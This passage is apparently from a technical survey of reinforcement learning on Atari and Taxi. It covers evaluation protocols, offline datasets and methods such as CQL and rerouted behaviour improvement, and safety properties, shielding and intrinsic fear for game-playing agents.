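Other ways of adding randomness have drawbacks. Some testers wait a random number of frames before the agent takes over, or start from a position taken from a human game. The emulator is deterministic after that, so methods like the Brute still do well, and waiting has no effect in Freeway. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones can be too harsh. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can be fatal. With sticky actions, an agent can release the joystick before it lands near the edge, and the previous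 move will probably not last long enough to carry it over the edge.

With sticky actions, what happens next depends partly on the last action the emulator carried out, which may not be visible in the frames. The agent's observation is therefore not quite a Markov state, though the departure is much smaller than the one caused by Taxi's fickle passengers.

### How researchers run the tests now

Machado and colleagues also recommended ending episodes only when the game is over. Some researchers had been ending training episodes whenever the agent lost a life. This can teach an agent to avoid dying, but it uses game-specific knowledge, and an earlier study had found that it can reduce performance.

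"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommends choosing an agent's settings on a few games and testing it on the others, because settings tuned on all 60 games may not suit a new one. It also recommends measuring training in frames rather than episodes, since good players survive longer and would otherwise receive more data. The usual allowance of 200 million frames is about 38 days of continuous play.

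Finally, they asked for the average score over the last 100 training episodes, preferably at several points during training. Many papers had instead reported the best policy found at any point in training, which hides a later collapse in performance. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high, for the same reason that the greedy choice overrates a rarely tried action. Anyone who wants to report the best policy therefore has to test it again.

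Current papers follow this advice to varying degrees. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) follows one of the stricter versions, with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives. Its agent uses the same settings in every game and trains in five runs of 200 million frames each, but only on ten games chosen for their difficulty. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) also uses sticky actions and the full action set, and ends episodes only when the game is over. According to the paper, most work with sticky actions still removes the joystick moves that have no use in a given game, which makes learning easier.

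Researchers often test on a selection of games because running the full set takes a lot of compute. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) uses 12 games. Five of them form Atari-5, a set chosen because its results correlate well with the total over all games. The other seven add particular difficulties, such as the unpredictable ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

Atari games are no longer a hard test for agents that can practise without limit. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) traces progress from DQN, which reached human level in six games in 2013, to an agent that succeeded in all 57 games of the usual benchmark in 2020. In Breakout, where a perfect score is 864, *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) cites scores of 168 for an early DQN and 837 to 864 for R2D2, a 2019 agent.

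"Superhuman" scores in Atari papers can still fall well short of the best human play, because the usual human reference is a player with only two hours of practice. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports that one agent averages 11,236% on this scale but only about 77% when 100% stands for the human world record. As of August 2025, no agent had averaged 80% on the world-record scale.

### Who played the recorded games

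In offline learning, the player that produced the data matters as much as the game. The largest public source is the *DQN Replay Dataset* by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, who trained DQN agents with sticky actions and saved all of the agents' experience from the start of training to the end. RL Unplugged, a collection of offline benchmarks that DeepMind researchers released in 2020, includes Atari data made in the same way.

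Kurin and colleagues published the Atari Grand Challenge dataset in 2017, using games that human volunteers played in a web browser. A fourth source is Minari, a public library of offline datasets in a standard format. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minari's Atari datasets were too small for comparing methods, so it uses Minari's software to record larger ones.

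| Dataset | Players | Size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN Replay | DQN agents during training | 60 games, five runs each, about 50 million transitions per run | Wide, from random play to skilled play |
| RL Unplugged, Atari part | DQN agents during training | 46 games, five runs each, 50 million transitions per run | Wide, for the same reason |
| Atari Grand Challenge | Human volunteers | Five games, about 45 hours in total | Whatever people of mixed skill chose to try |
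| Omi and colleagues' Minari sets | Trained agents | 100,000 states per game | Narrow, mostly the habits of a trained player |

The datasets differ greatly in size. At 60 frames a second, 45 hours of human play is just under 10 million frames, or about 2 million per game. The DQN Replay Dataset contains a billion frames per game, around 500 times as many. Each of its five runs has 500 times as many transitions as one of the sets that Omi and colleagues recorded.

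### What the first offline tests found

In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Agarwal and colleagues trained new agents on the replay data alone and compared them with the fully trained DQN agents that had produced it. The final DQN agents are a harder target than the average play in the data, which includes their poor games from early in training.

Ordinary DQN, trained offline, beat the original agents in 17 of the 60 games. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, raised this to 41. The best method, Random Ensemble Mixture (REM), beat them in 49. REM trains several estimates of each Q-value and applies the Bellman equation to randomly weighted averages of them, which makes it harder for one inflated estimate to spread.

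The paper was called optimistic because none of these methods included a special safeguard against actions that the data cover poorly. It attributes their success partly to the size and diversity of the data. But the increase from 17 games to 41 came from changing the optimiser, so part of the improvement over the original agents is due to better training rather than to what a learner can extract from recorded data.

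The result also seems to conflict with Ostrovski and colleagues' finding that passive agents failed to learn from an active agent's data. One difference is that the passive agents learned from a moving window of the active agent's recent experience as it trained. A learner with the whole replay dataset can sample from every stage of training, including early mistakes that the recorded agent later stopped making.

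Offline training can fail even when data is plentiful. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) trained DQN offline on the same replay data for longer. The network represented each picture with 512 numbers, but as training went on, these numbers increasingly moved together, until only 20 to 100 independent combinations carried nearly all the information. The network could no longer tell enough situations apart, and its play usually got worse too. This also happened with four times as much data.

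They traced the problem to bootstrapping, which means training a network on targets calculated from its own earlier estimates, as Q-learning does. When they trained the network to predict the actual returns instead, the collapse disappeared. A penalty that kept the combinations independent improved offline play. Without a simulator, researchers could not tell when the score starts to fall, so they could not stop training at that point.

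A more direct safeguard is conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a penalty to the usual training error. In its most common form, the penalty for a recorded state and action is

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

The sum is over all actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three actions. The recorded action and one other each have an estimated value of 5, and the third, which was never tried, has 9. With α = 1, the penalty is 9.04 − 5 = 4.04. If the estimate for the untried action falls to 5, the penalty falls to 1.10. Training therefore lowers high estimates unless the data contain enough good results to support them.

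This is a form of pessimism that doesn't require counting visits, so it can be used with images. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, a large enough α makes the estimated value of the policy no higher than its true value, with high probability. But the required α depends on how often each state appears in the data, and in an Atari game most states appear once or not at all. In practice, researchers choose α by trial, as they do the threshold in SPIBB.

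Kurin and colleagues used their recordings of human play to study imitation, comparing policies trained on demonstrations of different quality. Quality matters more with human data because the players ranged from beginners to experts. The five games include Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that early DQN agents learned almost nothing. People can supply successful episodes of such a game that a randomly exploring agent would hardly ever produce.

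### Why an exploring agent leaves an easier record

The best offline results on Atari came from the logs of agents that were still learning to play. Such logs are unusually helpful for offline learning. *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses logs from MinAtar, a simplified version of Atari with five games on a ten-by-ten grid. A DQN agent recorded 100,000 transitions per game. The share of actions it chose at random fell steadily from 100% to 10% over the first 50,000 steps. If the share then stayed at 10%, about a third of all the recorded actions were random.

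If a position occurred 1,000 times, spread evenly over the recording, random choice alone would have produced about 108 trials of each of the three actions in MinAtar's Breakout. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier example, the average return for even the least-tried action has a standard error of about 1. A machine controller with a fixed rule for that position would instead have produced 1,000 trials of one action and none of the other two, and C\* would be infinite if either of those two was the best action.

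A learning agent's log is useful only partly because of its random moves. The agent also tries actions it overrates, so the log contains evidence against many of the mistakes a similar network might make. Nurses following a protocol don't try treatments just because a future algorithm might overrate them, so their records can lack this evidence.

The log also contains play at a wide range of skill levels. An offline learner can compare good and bad ways of playing the same part of a game, and the later part of the log includes long stretches of competent play. By contrast, nearly all the data from a routine that has been stable for years come from one level of skill.

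The Atari datasets also have less hidden information than medical records, because the DQN agents chose their actions from the same pictures that the dataset stores. A doctor may notice that a patient looks frail and choose a gentler treatment without recording why. A learner could then attribute worse outcomes to the gentler treatment, when frailty was responsible for both.

Human Atari play falls somewhere between that of a learning agent and that of a fixed routine in how varied it is. Different volunteers make different mistakes, which widens the dataset's coverage, but few people deliberately steer into an enemy to learn how it affects the score. Players also rely on memory and react with a delay, so the last four frames may not show why someone moved.

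Omi and colleagues give some evidence that the source of the data changes which method works. They trained more than 160,000 policies on 114 datasets and ranked the methods separately for data from people, learned policies, hand-written controllers and other sources. This part of the study covered robots and similar continuous-control tasks, not Atari. The rankings from different sources had an average correlation of about 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Rankings from random groups of datasets of the same sizes agreed more closely, at about 0.26.

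IQL, one of the leading methods on data from reinforcement learning agents, was much less competitive on human demonstrations. Omi and colleagues had only seven human datasets, so the exact ranking of methods on human data is uncertain. Still, a method's success on agents' logs is weak evidence of how well it would do on records of human work.

### How papers from 2026 use Atari data

Omi and colleagues found that the simplest methods did best on Atari. Filtered behaviour cloning, which discards the lower-scoring episodes and imitates the rest, came first. Cloning all the data came second and CQL third, while BCQ, which restricts the learner to actions similar to the recorded ones, was far behind.

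This result is compatible with REM's success on the replay data. Trained agents produced Omi and colleagues' data, so copying them was already a good policy, and 100,000 states left little evidence about alternatives. Cloning the whole DQN replay log would mean imitating unskilled agents as well as skilled ones, so a method that can distinguish good actions from bad has much more room to improve on cloning. Claiming that a method is the best on offline Atari therefore means little without a description of the agents that generated the data.

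*TSN-Affinity* (Żurek, Faber and colleagues, 2026) used recorded games from expert DQN agents to test whether a program could learn five games in turn without forgetting the earlier ones. An ordinary network scored zero in Breakout, the first game, after learning the other four. The paper's method, which reserves some of the network's weights for each game, scored 97 and kept all its earlier skills.

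They also checked their data by replaying the recorded actions in the emulator and confirming that the scores matched. This shows that the simulator used for scoring agrees with the one used for recording. But the check can work only if the emulator is deterministic or repeats the same random draws, so it doesn't show whether a learned policy could cope with sticky actions.

The MinAtar experiments also differ from a purely offline test because the agents kept learning after they had trained on the recorded data. They played for another 300,000 steps, during which they could make early mistakes in the game and learn to correct them. Their final scores therefore measure how well a method uses recorded data as a head start.

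Some papers include Atari only as a brief addition. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions*, Khan, Nahim and colleagues (2026) tested their method, QDFM, on Breakout and Pong. They trained it with three random seeds per game and scored each policy over ten episodes. They describe the results as preliminary and do not name the dataset when describing the test.

| Method | Breakout | Pong |
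|---|---|---|
| QDFM | 32.3 ± 4.9 | −7.1 ± 2.5 |
| IQL | 28.5 ± 5.7 | −7.3 ± 2.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 25.4 ± 3.8 | −13.2 ± 2.1 |
| CQL | 22.7 ± 6.1 | −12.8 ± 3.2 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over the three seeds. QDFM leads IQL by 3.8 points in Breakout, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.3, so three new seeds could easily reverse the order. In Pong, the two score almost the same, and both lose by about seven points a game. By the reference scores in *Turning Sand to Gold*, QDFM reaches 117% of the human level in Breakout and 39% in Pong. A reader can't tell whether either result improves on the recorded play without knowing how well the recorded players scored.

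## A method tested on both Taxi and Atari: rerouted behaviour improvement

SPIBB's visit counts are of little use in a video game. Rerouted behaviour improvement (RBI) instead uses the probability that the recorded players would take each action, which a neural network can estimate for any picture. A new policy may change that probability only by a limited factor, so actions that were rare in the record stay rare. An early version of the paper, from 2018, tested RBI on Taxi and on recordings of people playing Atari games. *Constrained Policy Improvement for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, 2020) kept the Atari games but left out Taxi, and its title no longer included the word "safe".

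### Why a rare action needs a tighter limit

Suppose a record contains N visits to a state, and the behaviour policy β takes action a there with probability β(a). The record then holds about N·β(a) trials of that action. If returns have a standard deviation of σ, the estimated Q-value has a standard error of

σ / √( N · β(a) )

An action that the players took 1% of the time therefore has ten times the standard error of one they took every time.

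These errors do no harm as long as the new policy keeps the old probabilities. The harm comes from changing them. If the new policy π raises an action's probability by 0.2, and the action's estimated Q-value is 5 points too high, then the estimated gain in that state is 1 point too high. Sarafian and colleagues call the total of these errors the improvement penalty:

Σ d(s) · Σ ε(s, a) · [ β(a|s) − π(a|s) ]

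The first sum is over states and the second over actions. ε is the true Q-value minus the estimate, and d(s) is the discounted number of times the new policy visits state s. If the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state according to the estimates, its true return can be lower than the old one's by at most this penalty.

One action's contribution in one state has a typical size of its standard error times the change in its probability:

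(σ/√N) · |π − β| / √β

Dividing by √β makes the error larger when the change is to a rare action. In the record with 1,000 trials of one action and 3 of another, where returns have a standard deviation of 10, moving a quarter of all the probability to the rare action adds a typical error of 0.25 × 5.8, or about 1.4 points. Raising its probability by half, from 0.3% to 0.45%, adds less than 0.01 points. RBI therefore limits the ratio c = π/β. The last factor then equals √β · |c − 1|, which for a given c gets smaller as the action gets rarer.

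### The reroute constraint

A policy satisfies the constraint reroute(c_min, c_max) if, for every action in every state,

c_min · β(a|s) ≤ π(a|s) ≤ c_max · β(a|s)

With reroute(0.5, 1.5), no action can lose more than half its old probability or gain more than half of it again. A short procedure called Max-Reroute finds the policy with the highest estimated value within these bounds:

1. Give every action its minimum probability.
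2. Give the action with the highest Q-value as much of the remaining probability as its upper bound allows.
3. Continue with the next-best action until no probability is left.

Suppose actions A, B and C have old probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and C looks best, followed by B. Their minimums are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which leaves 0.5 to distribute. Adding 0.1 to C brings it to its maximum of 0.15, and adding 0.3 to B brings it to its maximum of 0.45. The remaining 0.1 goes to A, which ends at 0.4.

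A more common limit is on total variation, the total probability moved from some actions to others. With a limit of 0.25, the best step moves 0.25 from the worst-looking action to the best-looking one. The table compares the two limits with a greedy step, for a state with 100 visits and returns with a standard deviation of 10.

| | Estimated Q-value | Old policy | Reroute(0.5, 1.5) | Total variation 0.25 | Greedy |
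|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Action B | 6 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Action C | 8 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Estimated gain | | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard error of the gain | | | 0.41 | 0.85 | 3.0 |

The estimated gain is about 1.2 standard errors for both reroute and total variation, so in this state reroute is safer mainly because it takes a smaller step. The difference is greater for actions that are rare in the record. Total variation can move a quarter of the probability to an action that was never tried, while reroute keeps that action at zero because it caps each action at 1.5 times its recorded probability.

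PPO, one of the standard algorithms in the DeepMind-style grid-worlds, has a limit similar to reroute's. With its clipping parameter at 0.5, an action that looks better than average earns no further credit once its probability has risen by half, and one that looks worse earns none once its probability has halved. But the policy can still change by more than this. In the example, PPO's objective gives the same score to the probabilities 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25 as to 0, 0.45 and 0.55, even though the second set makes C five and a half times as likely as before. Which set PPO reaches depends on where training starts and how the optimiser works.

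A limit on one form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far two policies differ, does keep rare actions rare, but its effect depends on the units of the reward. With one common setting, C's new probability would be 66%, or 13% if all the rewards were divided by ten. Max-Reroute uses only the order of the Q-values, so the same bounds can be used in a game that awards single points and in one that awards thousands.

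The constraint does not depend on N, the number of visits to the state. The standard error of reroute's gain in the table would be 1.29 with 10 visits instead of 100, and 0.04 with 10,000, but the method would take the same step in each case. SPIBB, from Laroche and colleagues, accounts for the number of visits and has a high-probability guarantee, which RBI lacks. Sarafian and colleagues prove that RBI's new policy improves on the old one if the Q-values are exact, and argue that the bounds limit the variance of the penalty when the Q-values are inexact.

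### How often the ranking has to be right

Max-Reroute depends only on the order of the Q-values, so it goes wrong only when that order is wrong. Sarafian and colleagues examined this in the same two-action problem they had used to test the greedy choice. The table shows how much each step changes the probability of the better action when the old policy already takes that action 90% of the time.

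| Step | If the ranking is right | If the ranking is wrong | How often it must be right to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +0.10 | −0.90 | 90% |
| Total variation 0.25 | +0.10 | −0.25 | 71% |
| Reroute(0.5, 1.5) | +0.05 | −0.05 | 50% |

When rewards are normally distributed, the better action has the higher recorded average more than half the time, even in a very small record. Reroute's expected result is therefore always above the old policy's, as Sarafian and colleagues found. The balance between gain and loss depends on the bounds, and they warn that setting the upper bound, c_max, too high is unsafe. As c_max grows without limit and the lower bound, c_min, falls to zero, reroute becomes the greedy step.

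The argument concerns expected return over many possible records, and only one decision. Taxi offered a test of longer sequences.

### Two half-competent taxi drivers

In the 2018 experiment, two simulated drivers produced the record. Each followed the best policy in a different half of Taxi's 500 states, so in every state one of them took the right action. Because the states are ordered by the taxi's row, one driver followed the best policy in roughly the top half of the map and the other in the bottom half.

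The learner pooled the two drivers' trips. It estimated the old policy as the share of visits to a state on which the drivers chose each action. Its Q-values were the average recorded returns after each action, with γ = 0.9. These averages depend on the driver's skill as well as the quality of the action. The driver who knows the top half usually leaves it by the right road and then does badly in the bottom half, so the right road can have a low average. Extra trips by the same two drivers wouldn't remove that error.

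Small records lacked many state-action pairs. In one set of runs, each missing pair received a random Q-value between the lowest and the highest, to imitate a neural network's estimates. In the other set, each missing pair received the lowest value.

Reroute did better than the drivers' pooled policy at every dataset size and with both ways of filling in missing values. The total variation method did worse than the pooled policy when missing values were filled in at random. It also did worse than reroute on small and medium-sized datasets, but better on large ones. The greedy step did worst at every size.

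Much of this follows from the definitions. Reroute never uses the Q-value of an untried action, so random values assigned to those actions can't affect it. Total variation can shift all the probability it is allowed to move to an untried action that happened to get a high value. With large datasets, the estimates are accurate and larger policy changes are beneficial, but the same bounds still limit reroute.

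Default Taxi is deterministic, so a policy that always takes the same action in a given state will loop forever once it revisits a state. The greedy taxis got stuck this way and never finished the task. The other two steps kept some randomness, which eventually lets a taxi leave a loop. Part of their lead over the greedy step therefore comes from that randomness rather than from caution about rare actions, which makes total variation the fairer comparison.

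Building a model would also work better on Taxi than averaging returns, so the experiment shows how the three steps perform when the estimates are bad, not the best way to learn the game.

The researchers expected total variation's advantage on large records to matter only in small worlds. They argued that no realistic record covers everything in a problem with far more states, so reroute should stay ahead there. They used Atari to test this prediction.

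### Four games played by volunteers

The Atari data came from the Atari Grand Challenge, with roughly 1,000 recorded episodes for each of four games. One network cloned the players' behaviour. A second learned to predict returns by training on those the players obtained, which avoids the problems of bootstrapping. During play, the program fed each frame to both networks, ran Max-Reroute on their outputs and sampled an action from the result.

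The human recordings needed extensive preparation. People respond to what they saw a moment ago and tend to repeat their last action, so a cloning network learns mostly to repeat the previous action. Training it to predict the action six frames (a tenth of a second) ahead reduced the problem. Rewards and actions were also about two frames out of step with the images. In addition, the emulator used for recording moved characters on different frames from the emulator used for testing, which matters when an agent sees only every fourth frame. For each game, the researchers chose the alignment that scored best in the emulator, so the test was not purely offline.

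The experiments compared three settings of reroute against total variation, PPO and DQfD, a form of deep Q-learning that adds a penalty to keep the policy close to the demonstrations. The table shows the final scores from 2020.

| Policy | Ms. Pac-Man | Q\*bert | Montezuma's Revenge | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 3,024 | 3,401 | 1,436 | 634 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,519 | 8,562 | 1,761 | 678 |
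| Reroute(0.5, 1.5) | 1,550 | 12,123 | 2,379 | 709 |
| Reroute(0.25, 1.75) | 1,638 | 13,254 | 2,431 | 682 |
| Reroute(0, 2) | 1,565 | 14,494 | 473 | 675 |
| Total variation 0.25 | 1,352 | 5,089 | 390 | 573 |
| PPO, setting 0.5 | 1,528 | 14,089 | 388 | 547 |
| DQfD | 83 | 1,404 | 1,315 | 402 |

Reroute(0.5, 1.5) beat the clone in all four games. Total variation scored below reroute(0.5, 1.5) in all four, although its limit of 0.25 allows every policy that reroute(0.5, 1.5) allows. The extra freedom only left more room for errors from bad estimates. PPO clearly beat reroute(0.5, 1.5) in Q\*bert but fell far below the clone in Montezuma's Revenge. DQfD scored below the clone in all four games, and the greedy step did so badly that the 2018 version left out its scores.

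Widening the bounds raised the score in Q\*bert each time. In Montezuma's Revenge, reroute(0.25, 1.75) was slightly better than reroute(0.5, 1.5), but reroute(0, 2) scored almost three quarters less than the clone. Sarafian and colleagues blame the lower bound of zero, which lets an estimation error remove a good action. They think PPO failed for the same reason, since it tends to push the probability of actions that look poor down to zero.

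A simple calculation shows why this could matter so much in a game with long chains of necessary moves. Suppose a reward lies behind ten decisions in a row, and at each one the recorded players chose equally often between a right and a wrong action. The clone then reaches the reward about 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that the Q-values rank each pair of actions correctly with a probability of 80%. Reroute(0, 2) always takes the higher-ranked action, so it gets the reward every time in the roughly 11% of datasets where all ten rankings are correct, and never in the other 89%. With reroute(0.5, 1.5), a typical dataset with eight correct rankings raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.6%. Reroute(0, 2) does better on average across datasets, but someone with only one dataset will probably get a policy that never reaches the reward.

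The smaller differences in the table are much less certain. The 2018 version reported the same experiment with different scores:

| Game | Clone, 2018 | Reroute(0.5, 1.5), 2018 | Change, 2018 | Change, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,389 | 1,452 | +5% | +2% |
| Q\*bert | 6,921 | 12,675 | +83% | +42% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,784 | 2,425 | +36% | +35% |
| Space Invaders | 636 | 625 | −2% | +5% |

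The 2018 text already described reroute(0.5, 1.5) as a safe improvement in every game, but in its table reroute scores slightly below the clone in Space Invaders. Between the two versions, the clone's score rose by 9% in Ms. Pac-Man and 7% in Space Invaders. Both increases are larger than reroute's 2020 lead over the clone in either game. The large gains in Q\*bert and Montezuma's Revenge appear in both versions. In Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, the scores are better evidence that reroute did little harm than that it helped.

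### Safer than whom?

In Ms. Pac-Man, reroute(0.5, 1.5) scored 1,550, compared with 1,519 for the clone and 3,024 for the human players who produced the data. It is safe if the clone is the baseline. But it fails the first part of the researchers' combined test, which requires a mean score above the average in the data, though it passes that part in the other three games. Even the best setting of reroute reached only 1,638 in Ms. Pac-Man.

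Before any improvement step, the clone played only half as well as the people it copied. The researchers suggest this is probably because the pictures in Ms. Pac-Man are more complex and less clear once the software has reduced them. RBI can't limit this shortfall, because it only limits how far a new policy departs from the clone. If a clinic replaced its staff with such a clone and then improved it by 2%, it could truthfully report a safe improvement on its baseline, even though the clone would still perform far worse than the staff.

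In Q\*bert the effect was the opposite, and the clone scored two and a half times the human average. Good players survive longer, so they supply more of the frames. If nine beginners each last 1,000 frames and one expert lasts 9,000, the expert plays a tenth of the episodes but supplies half of the training data. The clone's policy is an average over frames, while the human score is an average over episodes. In Q\*bert this difference made the clone a harder baseline to beat than the average player.

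A single final score per game can't show whether a policy passes the other part of the test, which is a good result at a low percentile. The reroute bounds don't ensure this, because they apply to each decision separately. Suppose one action is fatal and the old policy takes it in 1% of decisions. If an estimation error makes that action look good, reroute(0.5, 1.5) may raise the rate to 1.5%, which would reduce the chance of surviving 100 decisions from 37% to 22%.

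### What Taxi predicted about Atari

The methods ranked in the same order on Taxi and Atari. In both, the greedy step was disastrous, total variation was unsafe, and reroute(0.5, 1.5) generally improved on the copied policy. As predicted, reroute also beat total variation in the larger world of Atari, at every setting and in every game. Total variation's failure on Atari is evidence for the explanation as well as the ranking. According to the derivation, the harm comes from large increases in the probability of rarely tried actions, and the Taxi experiments had shown this harm when random numbers replaced missing values.

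The Atari experiment used only one dataset size per game, so it couldn't show whether total variation would overtake reroute with more data, as it did on Taxi. Reroute's protection against untried actions also differs slightly in a network. In a table, an action that nobody took has a probability of exactly zero and stays there, but a cloning network gives every action at least a small probability, which reroute can then raise by half.

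The Taxi results did not reveal the problems seen in Ms. Pac-Man. Taxi has only 500 states, so the learner can copy the drivers by counting what they did in each state, and the copy becomes nearly exact as the record grows. The simulated drivers also had no reaction time, and the same software recorded and scored their trips, so errors from delay or misaligned frames couldn't arise. In two of the four Atari games, cloning and data preparation decided whether the final policy was better or worse than the human players, because it started far below them in Ms. Pac-Man and far above them in Q\*bert.

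### From safety to efficiency

Sarafian and colleagues then used RBI for online learning. In the two-action problem, RBI learned faster than greedy, PPO and total-variation steps when the better action had the more variable reward, because it didn't commit early to the worse action. It was slightly slower when the worse action had the more variable reward.

Sarafian and colleagues then trained agents on 12 Atari games and compared them with their own version of Ape-X, which learns Q-values from many copies of a game at once, and with published scores for Rainbow. All three methods tied in Freeway. RBI scored higher than Ape-X in 7 of the other 11 games and higher than Rainbow in 9. In Berzerk, Ape-X scored 43,868 to RBI's 12,159, which they attribute to the deterministic emulator. Near the end of training, the greedy Ape-X agent found a better strategy that worked every time, much as the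 Brute does.

These results are not evidence for or against the safety claim. The agents used bounds of 0.1 and 2, but they also took the greedy action 10% of the time so that actions with almost no probability could become more likely again. This could raise an action's probability from 0.1% to about 10%, a hundredfold increase that the reroute constraint is meant to prevent.

The researchers' own second set of scores is the closest thing to a replication of the experiment with human players. Other groups seem to have made little use of the method. In March 2026, a university catalogue listed ten Scopus citations for the 2020 paper by Sarafian and colleagues.

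## Unsafe states in Atari games and ways to prevent them

Rerouted behaviour improvement is designed to protect the score, but an agent can score well and still do something harmful. Losing lives while learning an Atari game does no real harm, so researchers who want to test whether agents avoid unsafe states first have to decide which states count as unsafe.

### Adding a definition of harm

Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Each property is a rule that marks certain states as unsafe. The console's memory proved too hard to interpret, so the rules use three other sources:

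- **Lives.** A state is unsafe if the life counter has just gone down.
- **Rewards.** In Boxing, an opponent who lands 100 hits knocks the player out, and the player can't lose points in any other way. The rule adds up the negative rewards and marks the state unsafe at −100.
- **Pixels.** In Assault, a player who fires too often overheats the gun and loses a life. The life counter can't distinguish this from being shot, so the rule checks the colour of the heat bar on the screen. Pixel rules took the most work and are the most prone to mistakes.

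Giacobbe and Kroening call their choice of properties "highly subjective". For example, one of their Bowling rules treats every throw that isn't a strike as unsafe.

Researchers also disagree about whether the same move in a game is unsafe. In Seaquest, a submarine picks up divers and has to surface for air. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, allow it to surface with one diver on board and plenty of oxygen. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, count this as a violation because surfacing then makes the game needlessly harder. Violation counts therefore mean little without the rules behind them and are rarely comparable across papers.

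Giacobbe and Kroening single out two groups of properties that an agent should satisfy. A property is "shallow" if the agent could always have avoided violating it by acting differently at most 10 frames earlier, which is a sixth of a second. Not overheating in Assault is shallow, because the player can prevent overheating by ceasing fire at the last moment. A property is "minimal" if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10% of the human score. Not missing all the pins in Bowling is minimal, but it isn't shallow, because the bad throw happens hundreds of frames before the miss.

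### How trained agents did

The evaluation covered seven sets of trained agents from five well-known algorithms (A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow). Each game was started 30 times, each time after a different number of idle frames. Play was deterministic after the start, so one run showed everything an agent would do from that start. An agent satisfied a property only if none of the 30 runs violated it.

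Seven sets of agents were each tested on 43 properties, and they satisfied the property in 72 of the 301 analyses, or 24%. All seven violated 24 properties, including the one about overheating. All seven satisfied only 4, of which 3 were minimal, and these account for 28 of the 72 successes. On the remaining 15, where results differed between agents, they succeeded in 44 of 105 analyses. Two versions of DQN from different software libraries also gave noticeably different results, so safety depended partly on implementation details.

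In most analyses, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. The paper concludes that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time, with relatively rare violations. That doesn't fit the results, because an agent that breaks a rule from all 30 starting points does so habitually.

The successes are also weaker evidence than the failures. If we treat the 30 starts as a random sample of the situations an agent might meet, 30 safe runs are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% at 95% confidence. The tests did not include sticky actions, which might have exposed more failures.

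### Do higher scores mean safer play?

Higher-scoring agents tended to be safer. The correlation between reward and the share of safe runs was 0.69, so differences in reward account for about half of the variation in safety (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, since an agent that violates a minimal property can't score well, and one that loses its lives early has less time to collect points.

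A correlation between score and safety also doesn't measure how safe the agents are overall. If three agents scored 100, 200 and 300 points and were safe in 10%, 20% and 30% of their runs, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the best agent would still be unsafe in 70%. In the real tests, no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%.

The correlation also doesn't show whether safer play brings more points. Giacobbe and Kroening got better evidence when they later forced agents to obey more of the rules, and the agents' scores rose only marginally on average. An agent that learns from the score alone therefore has little incentive to learn the rules.

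### Penalties and forgetting

Deducting points for unsafe states can fail to keep a DQN agent out of them, as Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) explain in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. The agent trains on a store of recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of that catastrophe gradually drop out of the store. As the network's weights keep changing, its estimates for the dangerous states drift, and eventually the agent makes the same mistake again.

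In one demonstration, a player on a hill earns more reward higher up but falls off if they go too far. DQN soon learned to stop short of the edge, but with more training it collapsed into a policy of always walking towards the edge.

Their method, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the danger of each state:

1. After each catastrophe, put the last few states before it in a "danger" store and the earlier states of that episode in a "safe" store.
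2. Train the second network on equal numbers of states from both stores to estimate the probability that a catastrophe is near.
3. When updating a Q-value, subtract this probability, multiplied by a fixed factor, from the target.

The danger store never discards anything, so the second network keeps training on old catastrophes. In the Atari tests, every lost life counted as a catastrophe, the danger zone covered the last five states, and the factor was 0.5. If the network's output gives the next state an 80% chance of being dangerous, the target falls by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

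Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1, the penalty is 0.5, and the best policy spends at most 1% of its time in the danger zone, average reward per step falls by at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The proof does not limit the number of catastrophes.

In Asteroids, the method raised the score and reduced the number of deaths. In Freeway, ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, but the agent with the penalty learned to cross the road. In Seaquest, the score rose substantially but the death rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way of playing in which extra points made up for the deaths. An agent will still accept a catastrophe if the reward outweighs the penalty.

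The size of the danger zone also matters. In a task where a cart balances a pole, some agents with a five-step zone kept failing because the warning came too late, so Lipton and colleagues used a 20-step zone instead. Whatever the zone's size, the method can't recognise danger until the agent has caused some catastrophes.

### A person who can block actions

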